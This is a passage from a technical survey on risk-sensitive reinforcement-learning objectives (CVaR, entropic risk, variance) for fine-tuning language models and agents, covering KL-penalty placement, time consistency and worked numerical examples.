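Leaving aside the KL penalty, single-turn fine-tuning gives a reward only at the end of the answer, so the stock never changes before the last token and the distributional Bellman equation has no intermediate rewards to add. The return distribution at a partial answer is a mixture of the return distributions after each possible next token, so the equation passes back only uncertainty about how the model will finish.

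A critic can learn this distribution directly from the final rewards of sampled answers. Passing quantile estimates back from token to token would be a poor alternative. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error bound is T/(2K), where T is the number of tokens and K is the number of quantiles. With 1,000 tokens and 100 quantiles, the bound is 5, which is larger than the whole reward range and so gives no useful guarantee.

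With a right-or-wrong grader there is even less to learn, because the mean reward determines the whole distribution. If a partial answer leads to a correct one with probability p, the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Entropic risk is then (1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(β)), and CVaR is the larger of 0 and 1 − (1 − p)/α.

*Start Classifying* (2026) makes the same observation and still finds that a distributional critic helps. It modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, unlike GRPO, trains a critic to predict the reward of a partial answer. The new critic predicts a distribution over 101 bins and is trained to match a smooth bump of probability around the observed value. The policy update uses only the mean of this distribution. With a 7-billion-parameter model on five sets of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.7%, and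 pass@256 from 38.5% to 48.1%. A critic trained with a classification loss to predict a single probability reached 15.5% average accuracy and 45.7% pass@256.

These gains come from a more accurate mean. On partial answers to one set of problems, the new critic's squared prediction error (Brier score) was 19% lower than the ordinary critic's. Computing CVaR from the bins would also be unwise, because the smoothing assigns probability to rewards that the grader never gives.

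*DisPPO* instead learns quantiles of the possible results of a partial answer, to give clearer feedback on individual reasoning steps. In *Beyond Scalar Critics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues combine bins with quantiles and amplify advantages in the tails, and they report a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO. The shape of the distribution does affect the policy in this method, but amplifying tails is not the same as maximizing a particular risk measure.

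Language about risk can be misleading too. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains a token-level quantile critic with a CVaR term in its loss. This term penalizes the gap between the predicted and target averages of the lower tail, so it makes the critic more accurate about bad outcomes but doesn't train the policy to avoid them. The method calculates an advantage for each quantile and updates the policy using their average. Because averaging is linear, the result is the ordinary advantage based on the critic's mean, and the tail terms can affect the policy only by changing that mean.

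*DVPO* is designed to be robust to noisy rewards. In dialogue tasks with a noisy reward model, it reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for PPO and 28.8% for GRPO, but the baseline already scored 86.3%. A later method from the same group, *DFPO* (2026), replaces the separate quantiles with a network that turns random noise into samples of the return. It also fits the averages of both tails to their targets. Both critics receive only final scores, so they can't separate noise in the reward from real differences between completions.

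Zhou and colleagues make fuller use of a distribution, although their goal is the ordinary KL-penalized mean. For each partial answer, they learn the distribution of final rewards when the reference model completes it. This target stays fixed during training, so the method needs no Bellman recursion. To generate text, the method multiplies the reference probability of each next token by the average of exp(reward/λ) over completions, then renormalizes.

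Suppose two next tokens are equally likely under the reference model and lead to correct answers 20% and 60% of the time. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the method chooses the better token with probability 0.75, which is optimal. Some earlier methods weighted each token by the exponential of its mean reward divided by λ, which would raise that probability to 0.98. This overstates the difference between the tokens because it assumes that the unguided reference model will write the rest of the answer, while a guided model can often recover from a weak start. Since the learned distribution doesn't depend on λ, the same network works for every penalty weight. Zhou and colleagues used a network with 1 billion parameters to guide a model with 70 billion.

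Among these methods for language models, only the risk-conditioned training of Liu and colleagues maximizes a standard risk measure over completions, the CVaR of the regularized reward. The maximization formula for CVaR requires only one quantile, so the method doesn't learn a whole distribution. A small network uses quantile regression to predict this quantile, the threshold η, for each prompt and risk level α. The prediction rises by one step when a response scores above it and falls by 1/α − 1 steps when a response scores below it.

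### Distributions over ranks and raters

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses quantiles to change the reward. A response's new reward is its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. Training then maximizes the average of this reward minus the usual KL penalty, so the criterion is still a mean. The advantage is that the normalizer in the formula for the optimal model has a known value. If there are no ties, the new rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizer is λ(exp(1/λ) − 1) for every prompt. But ranks discard the size of differences, so a worst response that scored −400 would get the same reward as one that scored −4.

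Reward models can also represent disagreement about a single response. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trains a reward model to predict quantiles and proposes using them for risk-aware fine-tuning. Suppose all raters give one response a score of 1, while 80% give a second response a 2 and the rest give it a −3. Both responses have a mean score of 1, but the CVaR across raters at α = 0.2 is 1 for the first and −3 for the second.

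A trainer could use this CVaR as the reward and maximize its average over responses. This objective would penalize disagreement among raters but not variation between completions, and ordinary mean-based methods could optimize it. It would protect against errors only where raters disagree. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, the predicted distribution is narrow, so using CVaR instead of the mean barely lowers the reward.

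## Does time inconsistency disappear when the model answers only once?

In the earlier examples where an agent abandoned its plan, a chance event, such as a coin flip that paid 0 or 4, came between the plan and a later decision. No such event occurs when a language model answers a single prompt, because only its own choice of tokens is random. *From r to Q* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both model text generation this way.

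Time inconsistency does disappear within a single answer. It can return when a trainer measures risk over a mixture of prompts, or when the model uses tools or talks with a user. These conclusions follow from definitions, not experiments.

### One prompt with fixed rewards

Suppose there is no KL penalty and the grader always gives the same response the same reward. A model that always gives the best response to a prompt earns the highest available reward with certainty, and any other policy earns at most that much every time. The first model therefore gets the top score under every monotone risk measure, meaning one that never falls when rewards rise. These measures include the mean, quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk. The model also gets the top score under mean minus variance, which is not monotone.

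The model also has no reason to change its plan partway through. If it is partway through the best response, finishing that response still obtains the highest reward. If it strayed onto another path, the best completion still available would be optimal under every risk measure. In the problem with two coin flips, such a model would in effect choose how each coin lands, so it would take the 4 and then the 3 whichever risk measure it used.

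If a judge's score for the same response varies from one reading to the next, risk measures can disagree about which response is best. A cautious measure may prefer a response that always scores 1 to one that scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. But the noise enters only after the last token, so no new information arrives during writing that would justify changing the choice of response. Randomizing doesn't help either, because under each of these measures a mixture of responses never has a higher value than the best response in it.

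Agreement about the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-step problem where one parameter p, the probability of staying in the current state, controls both steps. The mean return is 1.5p² − 2p + 1, which equals 1 at p = 0 and 0.5 at p = 1. Gradient ascent on the mean ends at the worse solution, p = 1, if it starts above p = 2/3. As β increases, gradient ascent on entropic risk reaches p = 0 from more starting points.

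Maddison and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking may help in deterministic environments, where an agent can exactly repeat a sequence that once earned a high reward. A risk measure can therefore affect how a single-turn model learns even when it doesn't change which answer is best.

### Planning under the KL penalty

When training includes a KL penalty, the penalty for always giving the best response usually outweighs the gain in reward, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Standard training is still time-consistent, but proving it takes a different argument.

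Let V(s) be the best attainable value from the partial answer s, counting the final reward and the penalty still to come. Because KL divergence adds up over steps, the trainer can charge the penalty one token at a time. At s, the model chooses probabilities π(a|s) for the next token a to maximize

Σ π(a|s) [ V(s, a) − λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) ]

where V(s, a) is the value after adding a. This has the same form as the objective for whole responses, with V(s, a) in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

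V(s) = λ log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s, a)/λ)

When the response ends, V equals its reward. Zhou and colleagues give this recursion as a known result and unroll it into a formula with a single average over the reference model's completions, V(s) = λ log E_ref[exp(r/λ)].

This is Howard and Matheson's recursion for exponential utility, with β = 1/λ and the reference model as the environment. It has no maximum because the formula already includes the trained model's best choice. Since β is positive, the value is risk-seeking about what the reference model would write.

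Suppose the reference model's responses again earn −4, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and let λ = 1. The first token is either a, which leads to −4 a quarter of the time and to 2 otherwise, or b, which always leads to 1.

| First token | Reference probability | Mean reward under the reference model | V | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| b | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

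The best model chooses *a* more often than the reference model does, although *a* has the lower mean. This optimism is justified because the same model also writes the rest of the answer, and after *a* it reduces the chance of a harmful ending from 25% to 0.08%. The value at the start is log(0.4e^1.71 + 0.6e) = 1.35, the same as the entropic risk of the whole distribution.

If the model solved the problem again after writing a, it would get the same probabilities for the remaining tokens. Standard training therefore has the time consistency of exponential utility. A trainer can also find the value of a prompt without working backwards. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it by sampling complete responses from the reference model. For example, with a reward of 0 or 1 and λ = 0.1, a prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time has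 a value of 0.77.

This result covers only the standard objective, the mean of the regularized reward, not methods that put the penalty inside a risk measure such as CVaR.

### Per-prompt and pooled risk

A training batch contains many prompts, and the model has no control over which ones it receives. A trainer can measure risk in two ways:

per-prompt risk = average over prompts of { risk of the rewards for that prompt }

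pooled risk = risk of the rewards for all prompts mixed together

For the mean, these are equal. For other measures they usually differ, because pooled risk also counts differences in difficulty between prompts.

Jiang and colleagues define their exponential objective separately for each prompt, and Liu and colleagues do the same with CVaR. Liu and colleagues attribute this per-prompt CVaR objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, whose algorithm actually pools risk across prompts. Pooling suits Chaudhary and colleagues' aim of focusing training on hazardous prompts.

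Per-prompt and pooled CVaR can direct training toward different prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and let α = 0.6. Per-prompt CVaR is 0.83 for the easy prompts and 0 for the hard ones, for an average of 0.42. Pooled CVaR is 0.17. A slight improvement on the hard prompts raises pooled CVaR but not per-prompt CVaR, because the worst 60% of responses to a hard prompt are still all wrong.

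When the grader awards only 0 or 1, the average pass rate determines the entire pooled distribution, so no monotone pooled measure can rank a model above one with higher average accuracy. Pooled CVaR, for example, either ranks two models in the same order as their mean rewards or gives them the same value.

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to get a richer signal from right-or-wrong grading by bundling questions. The trainer samples several responses to each question, distributes them so that every bundle has one response per question, and adds up the scores in each bundle. It then gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and excludes the highest-scoring ones, using quantiles that it tracks from batch to batch.

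All responses in a bundle share the same advantage. Suppose a bundle has five questions, the two tracked quantiles are 1 and 4 correct answers, and outcomes in the lower tail get double weight. The first correct answer then adds 2 to the advantage, the next three add 1 each, and the fifth adds nothing.

The credit for a correct answer thus depends on the other answers in the bundle, but on average it doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Ren and colleagues draw the questions independently, so each response is correct with probability equal to the average pass rate, and the bundle score follows a binomial distribution that depends only on this rate and the bundle size. A model that solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time has the same distribution of bundle scores as a model that solves every question half the time. Before clipping, the expected update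 therefore points in the same direction as an update for average accuracy.

Ren and colleagues report better results than GRPO with both one attempt and several. GRPO already optimizes something other than average accuracy because it divides by the standard deviation, so the improvement may not come from risk aversion.

### When the best answer depends on other prompts

The dominance argument extends to a mixture of prompts if rewards are fixed, there is no KL penalty, and the model can choose its answer to each prompt independently. Giving the best response to every prompt then maximizes every monotone risk measure of the pooled rewards. Other policies may tie with it under CVaR, because improvements outside the worst fraction α don't change CVaR.

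Variance breaks this agreement even with fixed rewards. Suppose prompts A and B are equally likely. The model can give an answer worth 10 or 2 to prompt A, but every answer to prompt B is worth 1. With β = −1, the score is the mean reward minus half its variance.

| Answer to A | Possible rewards | Mean | Variance | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worth 10 | 10 or 1 | 5.5 | 20.25 | −4.625 |
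| worth 2 | 2 or 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.375 |

The answer worth 2 has the higher pooled score. But once prompt A has arrived, neither answer has any variance, so the answer worth 10 would score higher under the same formula. If B's answer were worth 9 instead of 1, the answer worth 10 would also have the higher pooled score, 9.375 to −0.625. The best answer to A under the pooled score therefore depends on the value of the answer to B, a prompt that the user who sent A never sees.

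A deployed model doesn't recalculate the objective, so it would give the worse answer it had learned. Measuring variance separately for each prompt avoids this problem.

Pooled CVaR can also make the best response to one prompt depend on the rewards for other prompts, but only if one of the three conditions fails. The first condition, fixed rewards, fails if a judge gives one response to A a certain reward of 1 and another a reward of 0 or 3 with equal probability. With α = 0.7, the noisy response is better if the reward for B is always 5, as in the earlier mixture with a certain return of 5. If the reward for B is always 0, the response with the certain reward is better, with a pooled CVaR of 0.29 compared with 0. Hau and colleagues' counterexample to CVaR planning has the same structure. Pooled entropic risk doesn't have this problem because expected exponential utility is a sum over prompts,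 so the reward for B can't change the ranking of responses to A.

A KL penalty has a similar effect because it penalizes the changes needed to improve responses. Suppose the reference model gives responses to A worth 1 or 2 equally often, α = 0.5, λ = 1, and the trainer subtracts the penalty from the pooled CVaR. If responses to B are always worth −4, the worst half of outcomes are all responses to B. Improving the responses to A would then incur a penalty without raising CVaR, so the best model leaves them unchanged. If responses to B are always worth 5, the worst half are all responses to A, and the best model gives the better response to A 88% of the time.

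The remaining condition fails when prompts share parameters. Suppose a small network can learn only two styles of answer. The first gets a reward of 10 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, and the second gets 4 and 3. The first style has the higher mean reward and the higher average per-prompt CVaR (5 versus 3.5 on both measures), but the second has the higher pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 (3 versus 0).

Real language models share all their parameters across prompts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make objectives conflict even when they agree on every prompt. The paper studies pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a prompt with pass rate p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this weight is 3.8 for a pass rate of 0.1 and less than one millionth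 for a pass rate of 0.9.

Suppose half the prompts are hard and half are easy, with these pass rates. An update that raises the hard pass rate by one percentage point and lowers the easy one by two would raise average pass@8 by nearly two points but lower average accuracy by half a point. Barakat and colleagues prove that such conflicts arise when the extra weight falls on prompts where improvement worsens performance on the others, and illustrate this in experiments on mathematics and coding.

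Shared parameters cause trade-offs under any objective, including the mean. The dependence between prompts that comes from noisy grading or the KL penalty is easier to handle. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for pooled CVaR, a single threshold η connects all the prompts. Once the trainer fixes η, each prompt is again a separate problem: keep the expected shortfall below η small without too large a KL penalty. The same is true of the variance score once the trainer fixes its reference point y, so in either case the trainer has to search over only one additional number.

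### Tools and conversations

In a conversation or a task with tools, the environment can again behave unpredictably between decisions. *Turn-PPO* (2025) models an episode as turns in which text from the environment alternates with the model's responses. An episode with one turn is the case discussed so far. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), each new observation is a random draw that depends on the history and the model's latest output. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that transitions remain deterministic if the tool adds no randomness. This is true of a calculator but not normally of a human user.

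*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) combines the KL penalty with a probability distribution for tool results. The general recursion that Zhou and colleagues give for such problems treats the two kinds of randomness differently:

Q(s, a) = reward + E[V(next state)]

V(s) = λ log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

The value is still risk-seeking about the reference model's choices, but it is an ordinary average over the environment's responses. Standard training remains time-consistent because a planner can work backwards through both averages, but the value of a prompt is no longer the entropic risk of the reference model's reward.

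Suppose the reference model is equally likely to call either of two tools, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, and let λ = 1. The correct value is log(0.5e + 0.5e^1.5) = 1.28, and the best model calls the risky tool 62% of the time. Applying the single-turn formula to the final rewards would give a value of 1.89 and an 80% probability of calling the risky tool. That formula treats the tool's random outcome as something the model could choose, so value estimates designed for deterministic text generation can make an agent choose risky actions too often.

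Under CVaR, the older planning problem returns unchanged, and the best action can again depend on the reward so far. Language-model agents usually see the whole history, so they may be able to work out that reward without state augmentation, but they still need to keep the threshold η fixed throughout the episode. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's hardness result for mean and variance also still applies.

Agent training still mostly maximizes the average return, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does. In *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026) add a CVaR term for failure losses when training a web agent. They report a failure rate of 12.5%, against 14.4% for a version with budget and failure constraints but no CVaR term. The two settings also differ in their failure penalties and number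 of requests, so CVaR may not explain the difference. The result is also weak evidence about language-model agents, because the policy works from numerical features of web pages and may not be a language model.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a risk measure while the agent is running instead of during training. They add the safety cost so far to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott added the reward so far. Before each action, the system samples possible outputs and averages the highest costs, giving more weight to the worse ones. It then compares this average with what remains of a budget for the whole task.

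With this defense, the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks on agents using Llama3-70B fell from 87.75% to 43.5%, while performance without attacks rose slightly. But an average success rate doesn't measure whether the worst failures became less severe.

Pan and colleagues start from a limit on the tail risk of the whole task, and the step-by-step check doesn't enforce that limit either. Suppose each step costs 22 with probability 0.01, 2 with probability 0.09 and otherwise nothing. The worst tenth of outcomes for one step costs 4 on average, so with a budget of 10, a step passes the check as long as at least 4 remains. Over 20 steps, the chance that at least one step costs 22 is about 18%, so the worst tenth of complete tasks would all cost at least 22, more than twice the budget.

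Even measuring an agent's tail risk takes many runs, because few of them reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a small pilot sample to estimate which steps contribute most to the uncertainty in CVaR, then allocates more of the remaining model calls to those steps.

An agent's average success rate also doesn't show how it succeeds. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training doesn't consistently improve individual actions and that its benefits are clearer in later stages and after errors. An agent that has mainly learned to recover from mistakes may often succeed at tasks that allow retries, but this skill helps little after an irreversible payment or database change.

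## What does the KL penalty do to a risk-averse or risk-seeking objective?

Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the best response to a prompt does best under every monotone risk measure. The penalty usually makes that model too costly, and risk measures can then favor different models. Whether they do depends on where the trainer puts the penalty. Take one prompt, a fixed reward r(y) for each response, and a model that can represent any distribution over responses. For a risk measure ρ there are two possible objectives:

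penalty inside: ρ[ r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

penalty outside: ρ[ r(y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The objective measures the risk of the regularized reward if the KL penalty is inside the risk measure ρ, and the risk of the raw reward if the penalty is outside. The two versions are identical when ρ is the mean. Even then, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes, the objective is not standard reinforcement learning, because the regularized reward depends on the model. This dependence is mostly a technicality for the mean, but it changes which model is best under other risk measures.

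### Why risk aversion has no effect inside

The ordinary optimum, which maximizes the mean of the regularized reward, is π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. Its log-ratio is r(y)/λ − log Z, so the regularized reward of response y is

r(y) − λ (r(y)/λ − log Z) = λ log Z

At the ordinary optimum, the reward cancels out of the regularized reward, which is therefore the same for every response. In the running example, λ = 1 and the reference model gives harmful, adequate and good answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which earn rewards of −4, 1 and 2. The ordinary optimum makes harmful answers 210 times rarer, so the KL term adds log 210 = 5.35 to the reward of each one, for a regularized reward of −4 + 5.35 = 1.35. An adequate answer gets 1 + 0.35 and a good one 2 − 0.65, which are also 1.35, so a risk measure has no variation to penalize.

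It follows that risk aversion can't improve on this model. Suppose ρ never exceeds the mean and gives any constant its own value. Write G for the regularized reward under an arbitrary model π. Then

ρ(G) ≤ E[G] = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π_opt) ≤ λ log Z

The equality is the identity from the first section. The ordinary optimum attains the upper bound because its regularized reward is the constant λ log Z. No other model attains it, because the KL divergence between π and π_opt is positive unless π = π_opt.

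CVaR meets the two conditions at every α, and so do entropic risk and mean minus variance at every negative β. They therefore all have the same best model as the mean. The proof covers variance penalties because it doesn't require ρ to be monotone.

Liu and colleagues use an objective of this kind, and Chaudhary and colleagues also fold the penalty into the reward. The policy gradient that Liu and colleagues derive is consistent with the proof. At the ordinary optimum, it gives every response to a prompt the same weight, whatever the threshold η. Since ∇log π averages to zero, the expected update is therefore zero at every α. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the best attainable CVaR can change between neighboring risk levels, though for an unrestricted model the best attainable CVaR doesn't change at all. Their trained models still behave differently at different risk levels,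 so at least one of the idealizations must fail in practice.

Quantiles are an exception because they can exceed the mean. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong response with reward 0 half the time and a right response with reward 1 the other half, and λ = 1. At the ordinary optimum, both responses have a regularized reward of 0.62. But if the model gives the right response 51% of the time, the wrong response's share is just below α = 0.5, so the median is the regularized reward of the right response, 0.98. The median approaches 1 as the right response's share falls toward 50%, but drops to 0 at exactly 50%. So no model is best, and the objective favors models that have barely changed from the reference.

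### How far risk-seeking can go

Entropic risk with positive β also exceeds the mean, so it needs a separate calculation. Since r(y) = λ log(Z π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)), the regularized reward under any model π is λ log Z + λ log(π_opt(y)/π(y)). Its entropic risk is therefore

λ log Z + (1/β) log Σ π(y)^(1−βλ) π_opt(y)^(βλ)

The result depends on the product βλ. When βλ is positive but below 1, the sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if π = π_opt, so the ordinary optimum is still the unique best model. When βλ = 1, the sum is 1 for every model that gives every response nonzero probability, so the objective has the same value for all of them.

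When βλ is above 1, the exponent on π(y) is negative, so a model can raise its score without limit by making some response ever rarer. With the two responses above and β = 2, a model that gave the wrong answer one time in a million would score 6.2, although no response earns more than 1. Nearly all of this score comes from the credit for rarity, a large but unlikely payoff of the kind a risk-seeking measure favors. Among models that give every response some probability, the ordinary optimum now scores lowest. *DeepSeekMath* uses λ = 0.04, which puts the threshold at β = 25.

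Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, published the entropic result for control problems. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures of difference between distributions, indexed by an order a:

D_a(π ‖ q) = 1/(a − 1) × log Σ π(y)^a q(y)^(1−a)

The divergence D_a becomes the KL divergence at a = 1. The entropic risk above equals λ log Z − λ D_a(π ‖ π_opt) with a = 1 − βλ. For every positive order a, the divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Ito and Kashima prove that when transitions are deterministic, the ordinary optimum remains optimal at every risk level with βλ < 1, where the order is positive. They assume a uniform reference policy but say that the argument may extend to others. For a single prompt, the calculation above covers any reference model.

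### The best model with the penalty outside

When the KL penalty is outside the risk measure, every response gets the same penalty, the average log-ratio, so bad responses aren't penalized less for being rare. The risk measure then applies to the raw rewards and changes which model is best.

Suppose that moving a small probability ε from response z to response y changes the risk measure by ε(A(y) − A(z)). The same move changes the penalty by ελ times the difference between the two log-ratios. At the best model no such move can help, so A(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response. Therefore

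π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(A(y)/λ)

This is the formula for ordinary fine-tuning with a reshaped reward A in place of r. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) proves a general version and uses it for pass@k. But A usually depends on the trained model, so the formula defines the solution only implicitly.

For CVaR, the maximization formula removes most of this difficulty. The objective is the maximum over π and η of

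η − (1/α) E[max(η − r, 0)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed η, this is the ordinary problem with reward −max(η − r, 0)/α. Its solution and value are

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(−max(η − r(y), 0)/(αλ))

value = η + λ log E_ref[exp(−max(η − r, 0)/(αλ))]

The only remaining step is to search over the single number η. Between two neighboring reward levels, the value is a convex function of η, so its maximum is at one of the levels. With finitely many rewards, a planner can try each level.

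In the running example with α = 0.2 and λ = 1, the best threshold is η = 1, with a value of 0.895. The model then almost never gives a harmful answer, but it gives adequate and good answers in the same two-to-one proportion as the reference model. Good answers make up 33% of its responses, compared with 58% at the ordinary optimum. CVaR treats all rewards above the threshold alike, so shifting probability toward better answers above it would increase the KL penalty without raising CVaR. When αλ is small, the result is close to discarding every response with a reward below η and keeping the rest in their original proportions.

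For entropic risk, moving probability between responses changes the measure at a rate of A(y) = exp(βr(y))/(βM), where M is the trained model's own average of exp(βr). The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( exp(βr(y)) / (βλM) )

Finding one number, M, is again enough. A planner guesses M, computes the model, and adjusts the guess until the model's average of exp(βr) equals M. Up to a constant, A is the advantage Jiang and colleagues use for their exponential objective.

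### Two responses, worked through

Return to the wrong answer with reward 0 and the right answer with reward 1, with λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities. Under the mean, the odds of the right answer are e to 1, a share of 0.731. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, the best threshold is 1 and the odds are e² to 1, a share of 0.881. Under entropic risk at β = 2, the share p must satisfy

log(p/(1 − p)) = (e² − 1) / (2(1 − p + pe²))

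which gives p = 0.650. The table adds other objectives, as well as a harder prompt that the reference model solves only 5% of the time.

| Objective, penalty outside | Best pass rate if the reference has 0.50 | Best pass rate if the reference has 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.731 | 0.125 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.050 |
| Mean minus variance (β = −2) | 0.844 | 0.056 |
| Entropic risk, β = −2 | 0.807 | 0.077 |
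| Entropic risk, β = 2 | 0.650 | 0.185 |
| pass@8 | 0.513 | 0.206 |

If the KL penalty were inside the risk measure, the first four objectives would all give 0.731 and 0.125, and entropic risk at β = 2 would have no best model.

The risk-averse objectives improve the easier prompt more than the mean does and the harder prompt less. The risk-seeking ones do the opposite. With a right-or-wrong grader, each objective is a function f of the pass rate p, and the reshaped reward is f′(p) times the original one. The risk measure therefore has the same effect as replacing λ with λ/f′(p), a different penalty weight for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues prove this for pass@k, where the effective weight is

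λ / (k(1 − p)^(k−1))

and p is the pass rate of the best model. For pass@8 in the table, this is about 19 for the easier prompt and 0.63 for the harder one. A model that is right half the time already solves the easier prompt in 99.6% of sets of eight attempts, so there is almost nothing to gain from changing it.

With graded rewards, the objective can't be reduced to one penalty weight per prompt. Matrenok and colleagues show that optimizing max@k, the expected best reward among k responses, requires reshaping the reward itself. A small improvement at reward level r counts k F(r)^(k−1) times as much as it does under the mean, where F(r) is the probability that the trained model's reward is at most r. Improvements at the top of the reward distribution therefore count most, whereas under CVaR improvements at the bottom do.

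A small λ removes most of these differences on the easier prompt. At λ = 0.04, the best model has a pass rate above 0.9999 under every objective in the table except pass@8, where it is 0.59.

### Problems with more than one peak

If an objective is concave in the response probabilities, any local maximum is also a global maximum. The ordinary fine-tuning objective is concave in this sense, and *EXACT* (2026) uses this to prove that the optimum is unique.

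When the KL penalty is outside the risk measure, risk-seeking objectives are also concave. Choosing between two models by a coin toss adds risk, and the value of the mixture under a risk-seeking measure is at least the average of the two models' values. This applies to entropic risk with positive β, pass@k and max@k. Subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so a solution to the implicit formula is the unique best model.

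Under a risk-averse measure, the mixture's value is at most the average, so CVaR, mean minus variance and entropic risk with negative β are convex in the probabilities. Whether subtracting the KL penalty makes the whole objective concave depends on λ. In the running example with CVaR at α = 0.2, the model described above is one peak, with a value of 0.895. Another peak is a model that gives good answers 98.7% of the time, with a threshold of 2 and a value of 0.809. Gradient ascent may end at either peak.

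The problem is worse with a right-or-wrong grader. CVaR at α = 0.5 is zero for any pass rate below 0.5, so its gradient is zero too, and a model that starts from a reference pass rate of 0.05 stays there. At λ = 1, staying there is optimal, as it is for any reference pass rate below 0.27. At λ = 0.04, the optimal model would almost always be right, but the gradient at the starting point is still zero.

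When βλ is below 1, entropic risk with the KL penalty inside has only one peak, where the Rényi divergence is zero. Putting the penalty inside therefore makes the optimization easier, but it also means the risk parameter doesn't affect the solution.

### Randomness the model cannot control

In classical control, risk attitude changes the best policy because the environment is random. Ito and Kashima's recursion shows exactly where this randomness enters. It keeps the formula for V(s) from the previous section's recursion for tool use, but replaces the ordinary average over next states with entropic risk:

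Q(s, a) = (1/β) log E[exp(βV(next state))]

with any immediate reward added. The parameter β appears only in the average over next states. When a language model adds a token, there is only one possible next state, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and β disappears.

Risk attitude has no effect here because the inside penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward that the policy's own choices produce. Ito and Kashima stress that this result is not obvious. Researchers already knew that risk attitude has no effect in a deterministic system without a penalty, but the penalty makes the best policy random, and one might expect that randomness to matter to a risk-averse controller.

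When a tool's result is random, the offset is only partial. In the earlier example, the reference model is equally likely to call a tool that always gives 1 and a tool that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. At λ = 1, with the penalty inside, the best model calls the risky tool 41% of the time at β = −1, 62% under the mean, and close to 80% as β approaches 1. Wrongly applying the single-turn formula to this problem gave the same figure of close to 80%, so that mistake amounts to being risk-seeking with β = 1/λ. Ito and Kashima prove the general form of this limit.

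A noisy grader has the same effect as a random tool. If a judge always scores one response 1 and scores another 0 or 3 with equal probability, the percentages above still apply. The log-ratio can compensate for a response's average score, but it can't cancel random variation in the score that occurs after the model has finished writing.

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, extend the connection to systems continuously disturbed by noise. They penalize the controller's effort quadratically instead of using the log-ratio. Their risk-sensitive problem is equivalent to minimizing the Rényi divergence of order 1 − βλ from a target distribution over trajectories, but only if the weight on effort is proportional to λ/(1 − βλ). If that weight stays fixed, changing β also changes the λ that defines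 the target, so risk attitude matters again.

### Limited models and unfinished training

The invariance result also assumes that the model can reach the ordinary optimum. Suppose a small model must give response X with the same probability on two equally common prompts. X has reward 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, the only other response has reward 0 on both, and the reference model chooses X half the time. With λ = 1 and the KL penalty inside the risk measure, the optimal probability of X is 0.62 under the mean but 0.73 under per-prompt CVaR at α = 0.5. The results differ because no single probability gives the two responses equal regularized rewards on both prompts, so some variation remains for the risk measure to act on.

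Unfinished training probably matters more. Training starts from the reference model, so all log-ratios are initially zero and the regularized reward equals the raw reward. A risk measure applied to it therefore distinguishes between good and bad responses, wherever the penalty is placed, until the log-ratios grow enough to offset the differences in reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and λ = 0.04, the odds of a wrong answer would have to fall by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A training run is likely to stop long before that, so models trained at different risk levels can differ even though their objectives share an optimum.

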